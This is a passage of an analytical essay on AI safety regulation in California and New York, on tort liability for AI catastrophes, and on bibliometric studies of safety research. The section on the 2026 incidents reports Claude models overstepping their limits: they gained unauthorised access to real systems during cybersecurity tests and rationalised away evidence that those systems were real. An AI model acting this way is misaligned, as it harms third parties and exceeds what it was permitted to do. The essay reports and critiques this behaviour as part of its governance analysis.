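Wiener accepted much of this. His August amendments abolished a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave some of its duties to an existing agency. They limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and made the quality of a company's safety plan relevant to its liability. He kept the yearly audits, the 72-hour deadline and the protection for contractors who report dangers, all of which Anthropic had criticised or asked him to change. Anthropic (2024) wrote in August that the bill could now "meaningfully improve" the prevention of serious risks, but still listed concerns about audits.

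According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to nine, and its supporters included Anthropic, Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

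Newsom was right that a model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. But a rule based on use would mostly bind deployers such as hospitals and banks, which can't retrain the model. He began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That suggests he was considering the industry's interests, but not that its lobbying decided the veto.

### Damages for a catastrophe nobody could pay for

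Anthropic prefers liability after a catastrophe as a deterrent, but this approach has a weakness that law professor Gabriel Weil had already described. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters so large that compensation would be impossible.

Tort law requires people who injure others to compensate them. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a forum post setting out Weil's proposal, identifies two gaps in American law that weaken this incentive. Victims must usually prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances.

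Weil would close the first gap with strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that American law already treats abnormally dangerous activities this way, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Victims would not have to show which precaution a developer should have taken, something the developer knows far more about than they do.

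Strict liability still fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A firm worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, whether it causes $50 billion of damage or $10 trillion. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a claim. Weil calls such risks uninsurable and proposes charging for them in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If an AI system caused an accident that the company could pay for, but the same fault could have caused a far worse one, the court would add damages to reflect that risk.

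Suppose, as an invented example, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. A $30 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the company only $250,000, so a company that cared only about money would not take it.

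Suppose also that the release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident through the same fault. If courts add $10 billion in punitive damages to the ordinary compensation for that accident, the company's expected punitive bill is $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. If the precaution also halves the chance of the accident, it now saves the company an expected $50 million, which gives the company a reason to spend the $30 million. In general, for a catastrophe with probability *q* and harm *H*, and an accident with probability *p*, the punitive damages must be *qH*/*p*.

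The calculation works only if the company can pay. If the accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance instead, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which the company could not pay. A company worth $50 billion could pay only if the chance were at least 1 in 500. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave that February.

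Another difficulty is that a company may prevent the accident without preventing the catastrophe. In the example, a cheap patch that stopped only the small accidents would save the company its entire $100 million bill, but the public would be in as much danger as before and would lose the warnings those accidents might have provided. In a discussion of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a potential problem and replies that the formula should give heavy weight to elasticity, meaning how much the risk of catastrophe falls when a company makes the accident less likely.

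One way to do this is to multiply the damages by the elasticity, *e*, giving *eqH*/*p*. If cutting accidents by 10 per cent reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 1 per cent, *e* is 0.1 and the damages fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. The company's reward for preventing accidents then matches the public benefit. However, its expected punitive damages are now only $10 million, so it isn't charged for most of the catastrophic risk unless other kinds of accident are more closely connected to that risk.

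A court would also have to estimate *q*, the chance of something that has never happened. Loi and colleagues' complaint about false precision applies here, because a tenfold error in *q* would produce a tenfold error in the damages. American judges might reject such awards anyway. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If the accident in the example did $100 million of damage, the punitive award would be a hundred times the compensation.

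In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. The three scholars have the better case for the worst disasters, since a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. But the regulator has to know what to look for, and the prospect of large enough damages gives developers a reason to find out.

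Weil's earlier work was mostly on climate law, so his proposal supports the reply that specialists outside AI safety are better placed to study companies. The proposal also reached safety researchers quickly. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) interviewed Weil about it at length on a podcast about AI safety research, starting with an explanation of what a tort is. This division of work can succeed when someone explains the specialists' ideas to safety researchers.

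### Disclosure takes the place of liability

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate the most powerful models. Their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, citing tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about cancer. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047 (*SB 53*, 2025).

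Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored California's SB 53. Anthropic, trade unions and safety groups supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
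|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Company publishes how it assesses and limits the risk |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
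| Highest penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million |
| Protection for contractors who report dangers | Yes | No |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the dangers from models they use only internally, and give employees an anonymous way to report problems. The state can penalise a developer for violating its own framework before anyone is hurt, whereas SB 1047's main penalty required harm or an imminent threat.

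But the company still decides what to promise. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it complies with the law. Singhal identified this problem with making developers' own documents the legal standard. The $1 million penalty is also small, at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the main duties.

The committee listed the concessions legislators had made to opponents of SB 53. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, set the revenue threshold at $100 million and had a maximum penalty of $10 million. It also protected contractors and let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Most of these concessions reduced outsiders' power over companies rather than technical requirements for models.

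The result resembles the proposal in Anthropic's letter of July 2024. Companies publish plans and choose what goes in them, the state checks that the plans are honest, and companies have 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had requested. The result omits what Anthropic called the core of its proposal, shared liability when a bad plan contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic may have influenced the outcome, or legislators may have made the same compromise on their own after a veto. Existing tort law, with the gaps Weil described, still governs any claim for damages in California.

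New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators revise it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revised version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

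A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. In some respects it goes further than California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mentions added rules on who owns a developer, and an office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules. That office may matter more than the law's fines, because it can respond to weak frameworks without waiting for a new statute.

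Both states acted despite federal opposition. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. Successful challenges could free companies from even these modest duties.

This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety groups ignore developers. They sponsored two bills aimed at companies, and the first included audits, bans on release and liability. A critic could still say that they settled for too little in the second, but that is a complaint about their bargaining. Economic Security California Action, which had complained of Big Tech's unchecked power, also sponsored the compromise.

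### Subpoenas and campaign money

Lobbying for SB 53 brought some of these groups into direct conflict with OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments for the Action Fund, was by then working at Encode. According to his account, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy came to his house at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private communications about SB 53. Calvin believed OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. To avoid distracting from the bill, he kept quiet until Newsom had signed it.

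OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) quotes a post by the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, who wrote that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Johnston added that he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk was not funding him if it had asked only about that.

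Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He added that using a sheriff to serve subpoenas was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only commented on how to fit it with other standards.

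It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask who funded a group that had intervened in its lawsuit, but it is harder to see why the lawsuit required private messages about a state bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, such a demand takes little effort for a company with a large legal department and can occupy a three-person organisation for weeks. That is a form of corporate power, and its targets were people in the safety movement who had been criticising a developer. The episode is evidence against the charge that the movement pays too little attention to corporate power. It also shows that a company can put pressure on critics who take none of its money, which is not accounted for in the charge that financial dependence leads to neglect.

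Companies and their investors also began funding election campaigns about AI. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against what it considers excessive regulation. It soon said it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports safeguards on AI.

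Anthropic's gift helps the campaign for regulation compete, but also makes it partly dependent on a frontier developer. If Public First Action supported a rule that would cost Anthropic a lot of money, such as strict liability, that would be good evidence of its independence from Anthropic. Supporting only disclosure laws would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic already publishes much of what they require.

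### Who was to blame for the 2026 incidents

In 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. Between late July and September, Anthropic published three accounts of what had gone wrong, each dividing responsibility differently between the company and the model.

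The earliest account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July, before the company had found the fourth incident. Anthropic called the events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. It also said that both it and Irregular could have checked the connections and reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still described a failure of operational security, but also faulted the models for reasoning that favoured the conclusion they wanted and for being willing to do harm to finish a task.

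In September Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they had repeatedly explained away good evidence that the systems were real. It called the misconfiguration the "proximate cause" and said the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But most of the assessment is about the models' behaviour.

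The July account was the more convenient one for Anthropic, because an open connection is easy to close, while a model that ignores signs of real harm is hard to fix and is also what the company sells. This weakens the criticism, which some might make, that the company gradually shifted the blame onto its product. The September evidence against the models is also fairly strong. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. All three faced the same kind of scenario, so the setup alone cannot explain the difference.

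Anthropic remains responsible for the model's behavior because it trained the model. The September assessment describes a decision that probably made matters worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it reached a legitimate barrier. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it, expecting customers to prefer it too. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

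According to the August account, by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it paused changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automatic monitors. Faults like these can teach a model to cheat, and they result from how quickly a company chooses to work.

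These accounts trace a harm through the model to the company's choices, so they avoid the worst kind of neglect by framing. Their remedies are better tests, tighter security, more alignment training and a promise not to accept the same compromise again. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. None of those remedies would penalise the company if it made the same choice next year.

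SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report any of the incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model's deception of its own developer. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. SB 1047's wider definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The public learned about the incidents because Anthropic chose to search its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and chose to publish what it found.

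Disclosure laws may still help regulators who want to act. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, can sue companies for deceptive practices, and investigators can compare what a company did with what it said in the safety frameworks it had to publish.

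## What safety researchers publish, counted

About 3 per cent of the safety papers from leading AI companies and universities deal with disclosure, audits or standards. This figure is only a rough guide to neglect, and it has to be calculated from a study with another purpose. Researchers have counted the field's papers in several ways, and each time the amount of work on companies they could find depended largely on their definitions.

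### What three companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) asked which technical safety research companies already do, so that governments and philanthropists would know what else needed funding. They looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites and searched a large preprint server for safety terms in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They then assigned each of the 80 relevant papers to one topic and used a language model to check their choices.

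| Topic | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce a model's tendency to acquire resources or influence | 3 |
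| Honesty | Make a model report accurately what it has learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Replace current methods with ones that are safe in principle | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build deliberately flawed models in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 |

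Human feedback, the largest topic, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots much more useful. This gives some support to the complaint that alignment work turns into product development. Interpretability supports it less, because its commercial benefits are indirect.

Companies keep some of their research private, so a count of papers can understate their work. Delaney and colleagues also asked whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulators or make its products more useful. They found three topics with few or no papers where companies seemed unlikely to gain stronger incentives to do the work: safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms. Safety by design takes years and may never lead to a product. If several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear which developer is at fault, so no company has much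 reason to work on multi-agent safety.

A company that builds a deceptive model as a model organism and shows that standard safety training doesn't fix it has produced evidence for new regulation. It has also made itself easier to sue for negligence, because it demonstrably knew that its products might be unsafe. Negligence law, which is meant to make companies careful, therefore gives them a reason to avoid this research. Weil's proposal for strict liability would remove much of that reason, because liability would no longer depend on what the company knew.

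This analysis leaves out what people at the companies believe. Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms despite the incentives, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company might continue. They also warned that the three topics with weak incentives might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists, academics or civil society supported them. At least two of these topics have stayed rare. Oduro and Mírian Silva found 2,182 safety papers at ten large conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 19 were mainly about multi-agent safety and three were mainly about model organisms.

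The 80 papers provide almost no information about research on companies, as opposed to research by them. Delaney and colleagues counted only technical work on developing safe systems, and left out technical governance and ways of correcting a model after release. Their own report, a study of corporate incentives by people worried about AI risk, would not have met these criteria. Few people would expect a company to publish studies of its own misconduct anyway.

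### Deployment, disclosure and audits

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. To find the safety papers, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight", then used a language model to discard papers that were not really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178.

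Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divide each paper equally among its authors. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. By this count, safety and reliability papers made up about 17 per cent of the companies' output (255 of 1,527) and about 12 per cent of the universities' (438 of 3,578).

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, not only the safety ones, for keywords from eight areas where they think deployed AI carries high risks. The percentages below are shares of each group's total output.

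| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring and advertising | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
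| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| All eight areas | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) |

The rows add up to 70 and 220, slightly more than the totals, perhaps because a few papers match more than one list.

Strauss and colleagues emphasise that only 4 per cent of company papers address any of the eight areas, and they put much of the blame on commercial incentives. But only 6 per cent of university papers address any of them, so whatever causes the gap affects researchers with no product to sell almost as much as those at companies.

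Commercial motives seem to affect some rows. Companies give accuracy twice the share that universities do, and customers notice when a chatbot invents things. Universities give medicine and misinformation more than twice the share that companies do. Without accuracy, the remaining rows total 3 per cent for companies and 5.4 per cent for universities. However, the two groups give almost equal shares to disclosure, the topic closest to accountability.

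Universities may have low figures because they lack data, since the companies hold the records of how people use their models. That may explain why academics publish little on persuasion, but work on auditing standards or copyright law doesn't require private records. Another possible explanation is that many academics also take company money, as Abdalla and Abdalla found. Strauss and colleagues suggest a third, that a philosophy of existential risk spread from companies to universities and led researchers to look for danger inside the model. They did not measure funding or beliefs, so they cannot tell from their figures which of these explanations are right.

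The keywords are also crude. Strauss and colleagues classed only 18 per cent of the finance papers and 26 per cent of the medical ones as safety research, so many of the rest may just apply AI to banking or health care. But the medical keywords would miss a study of how patients respond to a chatbot's advice if its title and abstract didn't mention hospitals, clinicians or health insurance.

The two groups differ much more in how often their papers are cited. Company papers average 78 citations and university papers 22. Google DeepMind's papers alone have 69,453 citations, more than those of the four most-cited universities combined. Strauss and colleagues think their sample understates the companies' influence. The citation counts support Whittaker's view that a few companies shape what everyone else studies, although researchers also cite papers because they are good.

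### How the 3 per cent arises

The disclosure row covers papers that mention model cards or data cards (standard descriptions of a model or its training data), audits, or standards for models, evaluations and testing. The companies published 7 such papers and the universities 15. As a share of all the papers on generative AI, that is:

(7 + 15) ÷ (1,527 + 3,578) = 22 ÷ 5,105 = 0.43 per cent

A fairer comparison is with the safety papers:

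22 ÷ (255 + 438) = 22 ÷ 693 = 3.2 per cent

The second calculation assumes that all 22 are safety papers. Strauss and colleagues classed 85 per cent of the disclosure papers as safety papers, and applying that rate would leave about 18.7 papers and a share of 2.7 per cent. Rounding matters less, because the true sum of 7 and 15 could only range from 21 to 23. Both calculations use the totals split by authorship. Dividing 22 by the better-known figure of 1,178 would give 1.9 per cent but mix two ways of counting.

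The figure of roughly 3 per cent counts papers that contain certain keywords. It includes an audit of a language model for racial bias even if the paper never discusses the company that made the model, but leaves out a paper on lobbying, monopoly, whistleblowers or legal liability unless it also mentions audits or another keyword. Most papers in the sample also had to have a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, which a law professor writing about AI companies might never use. Papers by safety researchers at non-profits were included only if they had a co-author at one of the eleven institutions. The true share of research on companies could be well above or below 3 per cent.

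### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) asked whether AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large indexes of academic publications for papers that combined a term for AI with a variant of "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word related to designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the combined total after reading the abstracts and then the full texts.

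The papers fall into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The others, from most to least common, covered lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control over a system's goals, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing conditions, and undesirable behaviour such as a system tampering with its own rewards. A few papers discussed extinction directly.

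None of the eight types is about a developer's conduct. Much of the work under "lack of monitoring" tries to make the inside of a neural network easier to understand, although the name could also cover a developer's decisions about how closely to watch its product. This is some evidence of neglect by framing, because researchers treat a task that a company can perform well or badly as a property of the technology.

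The method exaggerates the pattern, though. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh adapted their types of risk from a list by DeepMind, an AI developer. They also excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe algorithms. A study of why managers ignored a failed test would probably have been excluded, even if it was highly relevant to safety.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's main conclusion, that safety research goes far beyond existential risk, also depends on their search terms. "Robust" is an ordinary word in statistics, and many people who study mislabelled data would not consider themselves part of the AI safety community. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where Ahmed and colleagues found much of that community's intellectual life. The 383 papers therefore include little work from the community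 that is accused of neglecting companies.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration rather than subject matter. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords matched about 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers, but also a great many irrelevant ones, so they used a language model to remove those. This left 6,442 papers. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

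Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking people who have written a paper together. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links join two authors from the same community, rather than a safety researcher and an ethicist. This share is their measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves.

That seems to conflict with another of their results. They built the network from the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the sample. Of these, 1,233 had only safety papers, 1,003 had only ethics papers, and 2,328, or 51 per cent, had both. If half the authors work on both sides, it is hard to see how five links in six could stay on one side.

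The answer depends on what happened to the mixed authors, which Roytburg and Miller do not explain. Their other figures strongly suggest that the network has only two groups, with no third group for mixed authors. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links stay within their own community. If there are 100 links between the two communities, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. The internal links then make up 491 of 591, or 83.1 per cent, so the three percentages fit a two-group network exactly.

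Roytburg and Miller seem to have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to the nearer side. They describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which suggests that they dropped them. In that case the figure covers only 2,236 people and leaves out the mixed authors, who make up more than half of the network and connect the two communities. Random pairing among the 2,236 would put about 51 per cent of links within a group, so 83 per cent still indicates a strong preference for collaborating within one's own group. If they instead assigned mixed authors to a side, the figure covers everyone but hides how many of them work across both communities.

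The 51 per cent figure is also flawed, because a researcher with ten papers on interpretability counts as mixed if a single abstract contains the word "transparency", which is on the ethics list. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers are mixed, so the share of people who really work in both communities is probably well below half.

Other measurements in the paper also suggest a narrower divide than the headline figure does. A chain of up to five co-authorships connects a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9 per cent of cases, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were assigned at random. But such a chain connects two ethics authors in only 15.0 per cent of cases, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

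Researchers can also learn from work they did not help write. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that 40 per cent of safety papers refer to AI ethics at least once, while 25 per cent of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Most of these references are brief. If safety researchers learn about ethics researchers' findings on companies at all, they are more likely to do so through reading than through joint work.

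Roytburg and Miller's study cannot show whether safety researchers neglect companies, because it counts work on regulation and power as ethics. Its ethics keywords include "AI governance", "AI regulation", "algorithmic accountability" and "power asymmetry". A safety researcher who starts writing about the regulation of developers is therefore classified as a mixed author, and one who writes about nothing else may be classified as an ethicist. The safety keywords do include "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom", so papers in the tradition of "Racing to the Precipice" could still count as safety.

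### What the counts leave out

None of these four studies counted research about companies, and all of them largely missed what non-profits and forum writers produce. Reports, legislative testimony, draft bills and blog posts seldom appear at machine-learning conferences, so the safety groups' work on SB 1047, for example, would not be included in any of the totals.

Nobody seems to have published a count of what share of safety research examines developers' conduct. Two newer studies come closer to such a count than the earlier ones.

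Oduro and Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. They compared samples of its classifications with a second model's and settled disagreements by hand. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 28 (1.3 per cent) were mainly about governance, strategy or similar subjects, and another 13 (0.6 per cent) were mainly about auditing and evaluation by third parties. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 555 (13 per cent) were mainly about accountability and transparency, governance and law, or auditing.

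The contrast is large, but some of it comes from the definitions. Oduro and Silva define ethics to include research on "unaccountable decisions", and safety as work on dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. The model could therefore label a safety researcher's paper on developer accountability as ethics. Oduro and Silva chose a narrow definition of safety because they wanted to test the one that companies use.

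The evidence about methods is harder to dismiss. Only 0.8 per cent of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4 per cent used audits, while nearly 5 per cent of the ethics papers used each. Researchers who never study a product in use are unlikely to notice what its developer did wrong.

But the small numbers in this count may not show neglect. Oduro and Silva found only 28 papers in total on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk, the same number as on governance and strategy. They conclude that safety researchers neglect even the catastrophes that are supposed to motivate them. It seems more likely that researchers publish this work elsewhere, in preprints, company reports and forum posts. If so, conference papers are a poor guide to the field's interest in both loss of control and companies.

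The other study, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, has the best sample so far. They expanded their earlier collection to 1,780 safety papers by adding work, including preprints, from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers, and compared it with 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences. They found that researchers in both fields worry about weak governance, but ethics researchers mostly see governance as a way to assign liability and keep developers accountable, while safety researchers care more about keeping a system robust and reliable throughout its life. This is the most direct support yet for neglect by framing in the research literature, although they give no figure for how many safety papers discuss liability.

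A closer analysis of a small part of the sample, however, found more attention to public oversight in safety papers than in ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified 38 safety papers that engage seriously with AI ethics and try to combine the two fields' concerns. Thirteen of them discuss whether public overseers have the knowledge and legal authority they need, compared with only one of the 21 comparable ethics papers. One safety paper, for example, proposes enforced standards for audit reports that are independent of the audited companies.

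Thirteen papers are 0.7 per cent of the safety sample, but that is a minimum, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this theme only in the 163 papers that engage closely with the other field or combine its concerns with their own. They would have missed a safety paper that proposed fines for developers without mentioning AI ethics.

### How to count research on companies

A direct test would start from people and organisations rather than keywords. Researchers would list safety organisations, company safety teams, university groups and the main forums, then draw a random sample of what each kind of source had published. They would report the results separately for papers, non-profit reports and forum posts, so that a few prolific bloggers could not determine the answer.

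Coders would then put the same questions to every item:

| Question | Possible answers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How far is the item about a company's decisions, incentives or power? | Main subject, substantial part, passing mention, not at all | Neglect of attention |
| If it describes a harm, what does it give as the cause? | The model, the user, a developer's decision, competition, weak regulation (more than one allowed) | Neglect by framing |
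| Does it propose a consequence that someone outside the company could impose? | Yes or no | Neglect by framing |
| Does it criticise a named developer, and has that developer employed or paid any of the authors? | Yes or no to each part | Neglect through dependence |

Coders would need to read whole texts. Ren and colleagues' study of safetywashing criticises Google DeepMind by name, but a coder who saw only a summary would probably classify it as work on benchmarks.

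Scoring a few known works would show whether the questions make sense. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" should score "not at all" on the opening question. "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" should score "main subject", with competition as a cause and penalties among its remedies. *Unmitigated?* (2026) is harder to score. It measures what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, and 178 of them were contacted so that they could correct the record. This is research on companies, but choosing them by stock-market value left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The coders would therefore have to record whether an item deals with frontier developers or with companies that only use AI.

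Two people should code each item independently, ideally one from each community, without seeing the authors' names. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show why independence matters. To check a language model's scores for how closely papers engaged with the other field, they scored papers themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 at first and rose to 0.68 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers. The reasons may have been good, but the second figure no longer compares independent judgements.

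A random sample of 1,000 items should be enough. If the true share of work on companies is 3 per cent, a sample of that size will usually give an estimate between 2 and 4 per cent. Classification errors are a bigger danger, because the subject is rare. Suppose the sample contains 30 relevant items, and a language model correctly flags 27 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 970, or about 49. It would flag 76 items in total, or 7.6 per cent of the sample, and nearly two thirds of those would be mistakes. People would have to check every item the model flagged and a sample of those it did not.

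The result would also need a comparison. Research on the safety of drugs or cars might be a better one than AI ethics, the obvious choice, since most people in those fields also study products and leave the manufacturers to others. A figure of 3 per cent in AI safety would look normal if the same share of drug-safety papers examined drug companies, but AI safety researchers would need to explain the gap if the share for drugs were 15 per cent.

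The most informative test of whether dependence on developers leads to neglect would compare what the same researchers publish before and after they join or leave a developer. If they criticise that company less often while it employs them, differences in temperament between researchers can't be the whole explanation.

Much of the preparation is done, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published a labeled collection of 1,780 safety papers. Another team could start by applying the questions about companies to that collection and add the non-profits and forums later.

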